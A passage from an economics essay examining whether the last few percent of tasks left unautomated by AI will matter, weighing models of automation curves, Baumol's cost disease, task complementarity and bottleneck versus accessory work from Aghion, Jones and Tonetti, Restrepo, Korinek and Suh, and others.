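| 99% to 99.9% | 10.5 | 1.4-fold | 6.8-fold |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 10.5 | 1.4-fold | 6.8-fold |

The curve never reaches 100 percent, but a real list of tasks is finite. On a list of 10,000 tasks, less than one would remain about 32 years after the 90 percent mark. That last stretch is longer than the middle of the curve, yet many people alive at its start would live to see its end. The end would come in the lifetimes of distant descendants only if the middle took centuries or the tail were slower than a logistic one.

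The growth rates matter because step 3 relies on the delay to make the last tasks unimportant. An economy may still look much the same after a decade in which it grows 1.4-fold, but probably not after one in which it grows 6.8-fold. Growth of 20 percent a year is far outside the experience of rich countries, but Korinek and Suh get 18 percent in their model once machines have made labour plentiful.

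The logistic shape is an assumption, however. *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019), for example, models automation with demand for workers in each occupation following an S-curve to its new level. This is convenient for studying how workers move between jobs, but it is not evidence that automation of the last tasks will follow the curve.

Data from the middle of an automation curve are little help in predicting its end. If the automated share of tasks rose in a straight line and took 20 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, it would reach 100 percent two and a half years later. If the remaining share instead fell in inverse proportion to the time since automation began, and 10 percent was left after 50 years, 1 percent would still be left after 500 years.

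Mertens and colleagues similarly warn that their projections for 2030 depend on the shape of a part of the curve they have barely observed, because most of their observations lie between 44 and 67 percent success. One alternative formula gave similar results, but they caution that others might not. At the pace they measured on tasks of an hour and a half, going from 90 to 99 percent success would take just under seven years if the logistic shape held. A logistic curve through Anthropic's two figures would pass 90 percent within about six months, but two self-reported points are not enough to support a forecast.

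The last stretch of automation is probably longer for some kinds of work than for others. Where failures are rare and serious, as in driving, each tenfold cut in the failure rate may take longer than the last because the remaining cases are harder to find. The last stretch may be short if a general system can learn the leftover tasks from a short explanation. A long last stretch is therefore plausible for much of the economy, but it would last many generations only if progress were very slow or ever harder tasks kept appearing. Recent evidence gives little support for either.

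## Why the last tasks may matter most

According to Step 3, if the last few percent of tasks take generations to automate, they will contribute little that anyone needs by then. The main objection is that machines will have made everything else cheap and plentiful, leaving the whole economy short of the few things only people can do. If so, the long wait makes the last tasks more important.

### Baumol's cost disease

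In 1967 the economist William Baumol described a pattern now known as the cost disease. Industries whose productivity grows quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those whose productivity grows slowly take up more of it.

In an imaginary town, 100 workers are all either carpenters or barbers. A worker can make ten stools or give ten haircuts a day, so a stool costs the same as a haircut. The townspeople want one stool for every haircut, so they spend half their money on each. Then new machinery lets a carpenter make 100 stools a day, while a barber still gives ten haircuts. Carpenters and barbers still earn about the same, because workers can change trades, so a haircut now costs as much as ten stools. If people still want one stool for every haircut, haircuts take up 91 percent of their spending, and 91 percent of the workers are barbers.

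The town gets richer, but by less than one might expect from the new machinery. It used to produce 500 stools and 500 haircuts a day, and it now produces 909 of each. Even if stools needed no labour, the town could not produce more than 1,000 of each, because all 100 people would be cutting hair.

Something similar has happened in real economies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest that automation may be why agriculture's share of GDP and employment is falling towards zero, and why manufacturing is following it in many countries. Growth may then depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". American farms produce only 0.8 percent of GDP largely because machines became so good at farming, not because people need less food. Step 3 is about tasks that machines have not learned to do. If Baumol's pattern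 holds, those tasks will take up a growing share of spending.

The prediction depends on how well one product can replace another. If the townspeople had accepted ten cheap stools instead of a haircut, the barbers would have gone out of business.

### The last 1 percent in a formula

Aghion and his co-authors combine automation and the cost disease in one model. Without the other kinds of technical progress that they also allow for, its production formula is

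Y = [β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the economy's output, K is the amount of machine input and L is the amount of human work. β is the automated share of tasks, which leaves a share of 1 − β to people. Machine input is spread evenly over the automated tasks, so each gets K/β, and each human task likewise gets L/(1 − β). A unit of machine input does as much of an automated task as a unit of human work does of a human task. Finally, ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It is negative when tasks are complements and positive when they are substitutes. (When σ is exactly 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes Y = (K/β)^β × (L/(1 − β))^(1 − β).)

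If machines and people are each paid what their last unit adds to output, then

human cost share ÷ machine cost share = ((1 − β)/β)^(1/σ) × (L/K)^ρ.

Now let machine input grow while the number of people and the automated share of tasks stay the same:

- If σ is below 1, the human cost share rises towards 1.
- If σ is 1, it stays at 1 − β, however many machines there are.
- If σ is above 1, it falls towards 0.

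When σ is below 1, output also has a ceiling. Since ρ is negative, (K/β)^ρ shrinks towards zero as K grows, and the machine term in the formula disappears. What remains is

[(1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = L(1 − β)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

and no quantity of machines can push output past it.

Suppose, for example, that σ = 0.5, β = 0.99 and L = 1. People working without machines would produce an output of 1. With machines doing 99 percent of the tasks, output is 1/(0.9801/K + 0.0001), which stays below 10,000 however large K is. The last column of the table gives output if machines did the last 1 percent too, so that Y = K.

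| Machine input (K) | Output | Human cost share | Output if machines did every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 101 | 1% | 100 |
| 10,000 | about 5,050 | 50% | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 9,900 | 99% | 1,000,000 |

The last 1 percent of tasks hardly limits output at first. Between the first row and the second, machine input grows 100-fold and output grows 50-fold. After that, the last 1 percent limits output almost completely, and another 100-fold increase in machine input does not quite double output. Automating the remaining tasks would add nothing to output in the first row, but in the third it would multiply output by about 100.

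The pay for a unit of human work rises about 2,500-fold between the first row and the second. But people's work takes only 1 percent of spending in the first row, so it could seem unimportant for a long time. Reaching the second row would take about 156 years if machine input grew by 3 percent a year, and 25 years if it grew by 20 percent.

The table holds the automated share at 99 percent, but machines would presumably keep taking over tasks, which would raise the ceiling. With σ at 0.5, going from 99 to 99.9 percent raises it 100-fold. The human cost share therefore depends on how fast machine input grows relative to how fast the remaining tasks are automated. On the logistic curve described earlier, each further nine takes about 10.5 years, so machine input would have to grow by 55 percent a year to keep the human cost share from falling. If each nine took a century instead, growth of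 just under 5 percent a year would be enough.

This is a problem for the four-step argument, which relies on the long delay to make the remaining tasks unimportant. If tasks are complements, a very slow last stretch lets the remaining tasks come to dominate the economy's spending. Step 3 is easier to defend if automation finishes quickly, but then the delay is shorter and there is less need to argue that it doesn't matter.

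Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks each year. People's share of tasks falls towards zero, yet they keep earning about two-thirds of all income because the tasks they still do become so expensive. But if automation were fast enough, machines' share of income could approach 100 percent.

The same work covers explosive growth, in which growth rates rise without bound. Whether this requires automating the last tasks depends on σ. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if machines do every task, because scarce labour otherwise holds it back. If σ is 1, automating a large enough fraction of the tasks can be enough.

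Weak links, the essential tasks that limit everything else, can also make an economy easier to damage. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, because breaking one link can cause great harm. One of his examples is someone using an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system.

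### The last 10 percent of a job

The same thing can happen within a single job. Gans builds on Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which a product depends on several essential activities and a fault in any one of them reduces the value of the whole. If a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others. A radiologist who no longer does routine triage has more time to interpret difficult scans. If interpretation limits the quality of the diagnosis, a task that used to take up a small part of the day becomes most of the job.

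When the remaining 10 percent expands to fill the day, each worker does ten times as much of it. Whether the same number of people keep their jobs depends on demand. If lower prices and better service bring in ten times as many clients, everyone still has work. If the number of clients stays the same and each needs no more attention, one person can do the work of ten. The task can then remain vital to the service even though far fewer people earn a living from it.

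Pay depends on which tasks are left. When software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with exceptions and conversations with clients. Fewer people can do that work, so the clerks who stay may earn more. When a machine takes over the hardest part of a job, more people qualify for the rest, and pay may fall. Gans adds that pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible prospect, because the employer then has an alternative to the worker.

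### Seventy years of automation

These results all depend on tasks being complements. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses American data to estimate how much weak links have limited growth and how much they might limit it in future. Charles Jones also co-wrote the model above. Jones and Tonetti label the March 2026 version of their paper, discussed here, as preliminary and warn that its numbers may change.

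Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, partly because studies of how easily machines replace labour in general nearly always find an elasticity below 1. The preferred estimate in one review of this research is 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Those figures include cases in which a firm gives a worker's task to a machine. σ measures substitution with the division of tasks held fixed, which should be harder, so they treat the estimates as upper bounds.

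Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of the economy's income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. A σ below 1 would produce this pattern, because the price of computing would fall faster than its use grew. If computing were a good substitute for other things, one might expect its share to keep growing.

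I would take the sign of this evidence more seriously than the exact value.

The ceiling depends heavily on σ. With 1 percent of tasks left to people, output can reach 720 times what people would produce alone if σ is 0.3, and 10,000 times if σ is 0.5. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a published range of 0.45 to 0.87, and at the top of that range the ceiling is over a quadrillion times. An economy would probably run out of land or energy long before reaching that ceiling. All these estimates of σ come from economies in which people still did much of the work, so they are weak evidence about the last 1 percent.

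To measure what automation has contributed, Jones and Tonetti start from growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in machines and labour do not explain. It averaged 1.2 percent a year in American private business from 1950 to 2023. In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a person. The switch saves nothing at first, but savings grow because the machine keeps improving and the person mostly doesn't. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

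They then estimate that if machines had kept improving at the same pace since 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth would have been lost. Better machines would have kept making the already automated tasks cheaper, but each improvement would have helped the economy less than the one before, as in the lower rows of the table. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is at least 57 percent.

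This result is striking, but it doesn't test whether the last few percent of tasks matter. By Jones and Tonetti's count, people still did about two-thirds of the tasks in 1950. An economy stuck with two-thirds of its tasks unautomated could be badly held back even if the final 1 percent alone would not slow it down.

The count is the weakest part of the work. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. Based on its answers, the automated share of private business was about 33 percent in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The tool can give a precise percentage for a year even if no one recorded one at the time. Jones and Tonetti call this step "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

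The main result is sensitive to these answers. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on the machines' lead over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti report no figure for the lost growth in that case. The true lead could still be larger, but their method would no longer show that it was.

The list is also a limited test of step 3. The published instructions, which are for the car industry, limited the list to tasks that people or machines performed both in 1950 and today. A new method doesn't count as a new task, so tilling a field is the same task whether the farmer uses an ox or a tractor. This is a reasonable way to keep the list stable, but it leaves out tasks that disappeared because nobody needed them any more. A list built this way can't show how often that happens, and step 3 predicts that it will happen to the last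 tasks.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which machines take over tasks in research as well as in production. More automation leads to more ideas, which lead to better machines and more automation. They run the model at two speeds, each with three possible endings: machines eventually do every task, people keep a share that shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or people keep 3 percent of tasks forever.

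In the slower simulation, machines improve at the same rate as they have in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference which of the three endings the economy eventually reaches.

In the faster simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. If machines can eventually do everything, income becomes infinite around 2060, once the last bottlenecks disappear. No real economy could have infinite income, so this result probably means that growth has become too fast for the model to describe. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year in 2020, about twice the actual trend,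 so its dates are probably too early even if its assumptions about machines are right.

If 3 percent of tasks are left to people forever, there is no explosion at either speed. Growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. A 3 percent remainder makes the difference between explosive growth and near-stagnation. This contradicts step 3 if the 3 percent really is essential. Jones and Tonetti assume it is by setting σ below 1, which makes every task in the model essential. Their formula has no accessory tasks, which are tasks that aren't needed for output to grow without limit.

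The numbers have also changed between versions. In a February 2026 talk, summarised in Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti put the machines' lead at 5 percent a year. By July, the fastest scenario had growth reaching 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

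### How far partial automation could go

Economists and people who work on AI often disagree in this way. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes these disagreements largely to weak links, which economists regard as a serious limit on growth. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the review of explosive growth who was then at Epoch AI, debated the point in detail in *The Great Inflection?*, published in June 2023. Besiroglu gave a 65 percent chance that AI able to do most human tasks would make growth at least ten times faster for a decade or more. Clancy put the chance at 10 to 20 percent.

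Clancy explains his doubts with a simple model of invention. Suppose that keeping growth at 2 percent a year requires many research tasks, all of them necessary. If machines do half of them and the displaced researchers sit idle, progress is no faster, because the other half take as long as before. If those researchers retrain and help with the remaining tasks, progress is twice as fast. But inventions also get harder to find. Suppose each task needs 1 percent more hours every year, and machines start doing another 1 percent of the tasks every year. The freed researchers then supply just enough extra hours to keep growth at 2 percent, and automation could continue like this for a century without speeding it up.

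Besiroglu replied that Clancy was underrating partial automation. He argued that if AI systems did 75 percent of all tasks, output could already rise 10-fold to 100-fold. People would concentrate on the remaining quarter, and a huge number of "digital workers" would make everything else abundant.

Much of the gap between Clancy's figure and Besiroglu's comes from differences in σ. In Clancy's example σ is 0, meaning that extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. The ceiling formula then gives a maximum increase of fourfold when people keep 25 percent of the tasks. That maximum rises to about 7-fold with σ at 0.3, 16-fold at 0.5 and about 100-fold at 0.7, so Besiroglu's range corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. Those values are within the range of published estimates for machines and labour, though Jones and Tonetti would consider them too high for tasks.

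Jones and Tonetti get much smaller gains from a similar exercise. They calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by less than 20 percent. This calculation leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If they moved into the remaining human jobs and doubled the amount of work done there, the same formula would give a rise of about 48 percent. Not all of them would be good at those jobs, so the true figure might fall between the two.

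Clancy replied to Besiroglu that machines have long been replacing dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human computers, while growth has stayed steady. By Jones and Tonetti's count, the share of tasks left to people fell from about 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023, a 3.5-fold reduction. Going from no automation to 75 percent is a 4-fold reduction, not much larger. With σ at 0.3, the past reduction would have raised the ceiling about 6-fold, but over 73 years that is only 2.5 percent a year.

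History is therefore compatible with Besiroglu's claim about the size of the gain, but it gives less support to the claim that the gain will arrive quickly. A 16-fold increase means growth of about 3 percent a year if it takes a century and about 15 percent if it takes 20 years. Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth most likely requires either full automation or a faster pace of automation. He expects the faster pace because AI systems can take over many tasks at once and investors can expand computing power much faster than a population grows.

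Clancy's steady growth also depends on machines taking over 1 percent of the tasks that people still do each year, so the number of newly automated tasks shrinks every year. Erdil and Besiroglu instead consider automating 1 percent of the original list each year, which frees a growing fraction of the remaining workers and finishes the list after a century. They conclude that if tasks are complements, the final tasks are "substantially more valuable" than the earlier ones, so growth is slow at first and extremely fast at the end.

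If σ is 0.5 and machine input on every automated task is practically unlimited, going from 50 to 51 percent automated raises output by about 4 percent, while going from 98 to 99 percent quadruples it. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that assuming unlimited machine input exaggerates the gains in some cases. For example, if machines supplied only nine times as much input as people do now, even full automation could raise output at most about tenfold.

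On this account, a lasting bottleneck delays explosive growth but doesn't prevent it, and the increase is larger once the bottleneck is removed. Erdil and Besiroglu think slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth altogether. But they admit that they don't know what fraction of tasks will resist automation, and that long delays could spread out the gains enough to keep growth ordinary.

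Clancy expects many small bottlenecks instead of one large one. Crops take time to grow, drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress, regulators have to approve new products, and audiences like to see human performers. By the time AI systems have cleared most of these obstacles, he suggests, the activities in which extra intelligence helps least may make up a large share of the economy. In some of them, such as advertising battles between rival products, one side's gain is the other's loss. People might then spend most of their income on work that machines don't do, as Baumol's pattern predicts, even though power stations and chip factories could run without that work.

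## When the last tasks do lose their importance

Even if bottlenecks make step 3 false for some leftover tasks, it might be true for others. A task could lose its importance if the economy can grow without it, something else runs short first, people redesign a product so that it no longer requires the task, or nobody wants the result any more.

### Bottleneck and accessory work

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo makes the most general argument for step 3. He assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Since some work is physical, he counts the energy machines need as part of computing power.

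He then asks what happens to each kind of work as output grows without limit. Work is a bottleneck if, whenever output grows this way, either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure. Work is accessory if output can grow without limit while both the amount and the value of one more unit stay bounded. "Accessory" is the term in an earlier draft, *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), and the later version uses "supplementary". The draft's examples include literature, fine dining, the work of religious organisations and perhaps academic economics.

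This definition of a bottleneck includes human work even when σ is 1. A fixed amount of that work is then enough for unlimited growth, but each hour of it becomes ever more valuable. The same is true for any finite σ above 1, even though the human share of costs then falls towards zero. A task is accessory only if an extra hour of it never needs to be worth more than some fixed amount.

Suppose a unit of computing power adds $1 to output wherever a firm uses it, and a machine uses 500 units to do an hour of someone's work. The firm leaves the work to people as long as the hour is worth less than $500. If the work is a bottleneck, the value of an hour keeps rising because the economy needs more of the work than people can supply. Once it reaches $500, machines start doing the work too. If the work is accessory, the value of an hour might settle at $80, and machines would never take over the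 work because the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

Restrepo concludes that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but that some accessory work may stay with people forever. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power.

This is a much better reason to believe step 3 than the passage of time. The tasks that only people still do at the end would be the ones growth doesn't depend on, because any other task would have become valuable enough to automate.

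The same comparison limits pay. Once machines can do the work, no firm will pay a person more than $500 for that hour, even if the economy becomes a thousand times larger. Wages stay positive, but labour's share of income falls towards zero. While no machine can copy a skill at any price, workers who have it may earn far more than $500 an hour. Their pay drops suddenly if computing power is plentiful when machines can do the last task that uses the skill.

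Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of the timing. He puts the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second, up from 10^18 in 2007, and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18, which makes roughly 10^26 to 10^28 for all the brains in the world. If computing power keeps growing at its pace since 2007, computers would match that total in about 30 to 42 years, and some 12 years later labour's share could be no more than 1 percent. This assumes that AGI exists by then and that reproducing a person's work takes as much computing as a brain does.

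In Restrepo's model, workers as a group still earn more than they would in an economy without AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without it and produce what people produced before. In *Discussion*, a published comment on his work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that this comparison starts from no automation at all, so workers who move from today's partial automation to full automation might earn less.

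Thompson and his co-authors also show that Restrepo doesn't need to assume machines can do every task. For growth to continue, it is enough that machines can do some set of tasks that lets output grow without limit as the amounts of those tasks grow without limit. This is close to Karnofsky's point about computers, robots and solar panels that contribute to one another's growth. It also makes step 3 easier to defend, because a task outside the set could stay unautomated forever without stopping growth.

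### Bottlenecks that machines might never clear

Some bottlenecks may be impossible or too expensive to automate. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) adds this possibility to Restrepo's framework. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often find it harder to walk or handle objects than to do mathematics. Bara therefore assumes that physical tasks take much more computing power to automate than cognitive ones, and that some physical bottlenecks would take an infinite amount.

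If σ between cognitive and physical work is 1 and people do all the physical work, labour's share of income stays constant however much computing power there is. If physical work has a weight of one half in production, people keep half of all income, and output grows half as fast as computing power if the amount and productivity of human work stay the same. Labour can also keep a share when automating physical work would take a finite amount of computing power, as long as computing power stops growing before it reaches that amount.

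It is hard to believe that automating these tasks would have an infinite cost. Bara estimates that real-time robot control takes 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, which is no more than Restrepo's upper estimate for the human brain. People already do these tasks with a finite brain and a body that runs on food, so it would be strange if no machine ever could. A very high but finite cost is more plausible, but it would only delay automation.

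In Bara's example of a long delay, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. However, he enters a computing capacity of 10^22 operations per second as if it were per year, and correcting this cuts the 92 years to about six. He also assumes a workforce of only about 500,000 people. With 3.5 billion, the corrected figure rises to about 50 years. The mechanism is sound, but I wouldn't rely on the dates.

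*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is checking what machines do. In its model, a firm that runs more and more AI agents without enough human oversight gets "counterfeit utility", work that looks useful but erodes the capital stock. People would still be needed to decide what they want and verify that they got it. Restrepo rules this out by assuming that AI systems need no human guidance. Who is right depends largely on whether AI systems can reliably check one another's work, a question that can't be settled with either model.

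Restrepo's other assumption is also open to doubt. Thompson and colleagues cite data in which the annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. Chips for parallel computing have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that employing people for some visual tasks that machines can already do would make sense for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year.

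### When land or minerals run short

A task can stop being the main limit on output because something else takes its place. Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario has an endless tail of human tasks, and wages rise forever. They then add a fixed factor, such as land or minerals, and assume that it receives 10 percent of income. With this change, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce, meaning that an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra unit of capital.

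In the model, labour stays scarce only while the automated share of tasks is below K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. With nine units of capital for every unit of labour, the threshold is 90 percent. Above it, the human-only tasks can't employ everyone, so some people do automated tasks alongside machines, and everyone's wage equals the return on a machine.

If investors can keep adding capital, the threshold can stay above the level of automation. But if a factor such as land or metal is fixed, each new machine has less of it to work with and adds less to output than the one before. Investors eventually stop expanding the capital stock, and the threshold stops rising. Automation keeps approaching 100 percent, so it must cross the threshold, even though there are always tasks that only people can do.

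This is the best case for step 3 if tasks never run out, but it concerns the price of labour, not whether anyone needs the tasks. If only people can do 39 percent of tasks at the start of the simulation, as in the original scenario, only people can still do about 31 percent in year 25. Korinek and Suh treat tasks as complements, so output in their model would fall to zero if people stopped doing them. Labour would be cheap but still essential, as with farming now.

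The dates also depend heavily on the amount of the fixed factor, which Korinek and Suh don't specify in their description of the simulation. In their formula, ten times as much land or metal supports roughly ten times as much capital. The human share of tasks then has to fall to a tenth of its previous level before labour is certain to lose its scarcity, which takes another 230 years at the scenario's pace of 1 percent a year.

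Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would weaken the result. Korinek and Suh also simulate a case in which machines do research, and wages in it rise faster and faster. They think both forces are likely to operate, but leave a model that combines them to future work.

### Designing the human step away

A firm can sometimes remove a human task without building a machine that does it. For example, a waiter traditionally listens to an order, writes it down and takes it to the kitchen. With a tablet or a QR code, diners enter the order themselves, so the restaurant doesn't need a robot that can understand a family changing its order in a noisy room.

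*AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, a paper from the US think tank EIG, describes how little automation has changed the job of waiting tables. In theory, restaurants have been able to automate it for over a decade, yet 1.9 million people in the United States still do it. Official forecasters expect that number to fall by 1 percent in the next decade. At the restaurant chain Olive Garden, diners can order and pay on a tablet, but a waiter still greets them, offers to take their order and checks on them during the meal.

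So redesign made one step unnecessary, but the rest of the job survived. It passed the step to customers instead of a machine, which works only while there are customers. The telegraph operators who disappeared after 1950 are a clearer example. People only wanted their messages to arrive, and a telephone carries a voice without anyone having to turn the message into code.

Redesign probably works best for tasks like that one, where people care only about the result. But it is a poor reason to believe that every leftover step will disappear, because nobody can count on an invention they can't yet describe.

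### What later generations want

Restrepo says the boundary between bottleneck work and other work depends partly on future people's preferences and attitudes. If they stop wanting something, the task that produced it no longer matters to them, as happened with boardinghouses. They might also want something only because a person made it.

The economist Alex Imas calls this second kind of production the relational sector, which he defined on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services whose value comes partly from human involvement. In *What will be scarce?*, he expects a growing share of spending to go to this sector as machines make ordinary goods cheap, much as workers once left farms for factories and offices.

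He has some experimental evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that in a study with Kristof Madarasz, people would pay about twice as much for an identical good when they learned that a random group of others would not be able to buy it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, the premium shrank sharply when AI had helped to make the product, because people saw such products as easy to reproduce. These experiments tested people with today's incomes and habits, so they provide little evidence about buyers who are a hundred times richer.

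The economist Philip Trammell makes a similar objection in an exchange with Imas. Someone who wanted to know how much an American with $40,000 a year spends on human service would learn little from the household of a medieval lord with 40 times the average income. By the same reasoning, the budgets of today's billionaires may not show what much richer people will buy.

Economists also disagree about whether machines could ever replace the human element. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI system that matched the best therapists in the world, knew them perfectly and never got tired. He suggests that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch. Thompson and his co-authors reply that it can't for athletes, because the audience cares about human struggle and achievement. Chess is evidence for their view, since people still watch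 grandmasters play decades after computers became stronger than any person. Restrepo may be closer to right about therapy, since many patients mainly want to get better.

Work that people value for being human can take up nearly all spending without being necessary. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives an example in which a person's well-being is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

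where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of well-being, and human work can never add more than one. If human work stays at 1 and the price of each good reflects what a little more of it is worth, the example works out as follows.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Human work's share of spending | Well-being lost without human work |
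|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 52% | 6% |
| 10 | 99% | 6% |

People in the last row have almost all the machine-made goods they could want, so one more is worth almost nothing to them. They spend nearly all their money on human work, but would lose only 6 percent of their well-being without it. Farming is the reverse, since it makes up a tiny share of costs but losing it would wipe out all well-being. The essay's author still expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero in the end, so the example shows only that a high share is possible.

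Keeping tasks for people can also greatly reduce output. Korinek and Suh call work that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs". They consider a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, in a scenario where machines could otherwise do everything within 20 years. The government starts slowing automation after year 14. Wages keep growing, but the economy eventually loses almost 100 percent of the output it could have had.

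The cost is so high because every task in the model complements the others, so reserving some of them for people creates a permanent bottleneck. If people reserve only accessory tasks, such as conducting weddings, the economy can keep growing. A rule that only humans may approve new power stations would limit that growth.

Whether the last tasks matter therefore depends on who is judging. People alive now might be sorry that nobody will write novels by hand in 2300, but readers then may not mind. Step 3 is about what people need "by then", so the standard of people living then seems to be the relevant one. That standard makes the step rather easy to satisfy, because any loss becomes unimportant if people stop minding it. But the step can also fail by that standard, if richer descendants come to care more about human work than people do now.

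The people who do the work may have another view. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that work also provides identity, status and social connection, so losing a paid task is different from losing a valued role. Restrepo ends with a similar worry that people whose work no longer raises living standards lose the sense that others would miss their work.

None of these standards is right for full machine autonomy. If every human died, demand for the work of athletes and priests would disappear along with the supply. Even if such work had accounted for 99 percent of spending the day before, the power stations could still run. Human verification is different if *Some Simple Economics of AGI* is right that unchecked AI labour damages the capital stock, because machines that wear out their own factories can't maintain themselves.

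### Conditions in the economy and assumptions in the models

Redesign and changing wants both occur in the real economy. Restaurants have removed steps that waiters once had to do, and people pay more for some things because other people make them. It is unclear how often either will affect the last tasks.

Land and minerals are also limited in reality, but Korinek and Suh assume in their simulation that these resources receive 10 percent of income. They also assume a formula that keeps this share constant however scarce the resources become.

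Economists could partly test Restrepo's distinction by checking whether the price of a task keeps rising as the economy grows around it, but past data cannot prove that the price will stay bounded forever. His conclusion that machines take over every bottleneck assumes that every task can be done with a finite amount of computing power, that computing power grows without limit and that doubling computing power and labour doubles output. Bara's infinite costs are an assumption too. Even if all of Restrepo's assumptions hold, he proves only that machines take over every bottleneck eventually, and a bottleneck could hold back the economy for centuries before then.

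## Whether the tasks that matter get automated sooner

How long a bottleneck lasts depends partly on how hard people try to remove it. A task that holds back output becomes expensive, so people could save more by automating it. lydianottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, calls this "endogenous automation" and credits Phil Trammell with pointing it out. On this view, labour's share of income might fall even if ever harder tasks for humans kept appearing, because high wages would give people a reason to automate those tasks.

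This puts step 2 of the argument, that the last tasks wait for distant descendants, in tension with step 3, that those tasks contribute little by then. People have a strong reason to automate a task long before then if it contributes a lot. A task that contributes little may never be automated, because distant descendants have no more reason to automate it than anyone else.

So the tasks left at the end will not be a random sample. Some will remain because nobody has managed to automate them despite the reward, others because people do them so cheaply that nobody builds a machine, and the rest because law or custom protects them. Only the second reason suggests that a task is unimportant, since a task that is protected or very hard to automate could limit the whole economy.

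A task's low price is imperfect evidence that it is unimportant. The reward for automating a task depends on what people pay for it, not on what they would lose without it. Replacing American farm employees, for example, would save at most their pay, which is a tiny fraction of what losing the harvest would cost. A vital task can therefore be too cheap to be worth automating while workers are plentiful.

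### Workers who train their replacements

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which scarce tasks attract automation without anyone planning it. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so whichever is cheaper does the work. People are equally productive at every task. A machine's productivity at task i is

f_i × D_i^η,

where D_i is the amount of data about the task and f_i is how useful data is for it. The exponent η lies between 0 and 1, so extra data helps less and less. With η at 0.2, a machine needs 32 times as much data to become twice as productive.

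Each unit of a task produced by a person or a machine adds a unit of data about that task, and the data never wears out. In the basic version of the model, the numbers of workers and machines are fixed, and data about a task is useful only for that task.

If tasks are complements, extra machines go to the automated tasks that machines do worst, and displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain. All this work produces data about the scarce tasks, so the people doing them gradually train the machines that replace them.

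Farboodi and colleagues prove that the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent whenever σ is at most 1/η. This condition covers all complements and some substitutes. If η is 0.2, for example, it holds for every σ up to 5.

The proof for complements starts from the assumption that automation stops for good at some level, say 90 percent. Data would still accumulate, so machines would get better without limit at every task, including the next one to be automated. The output of the automated tasks would become so plentiful that hiring a machine would cost almost nothing compared with hiring a person. A firm would then use a machine for the next task too, which contradicts the assumption.

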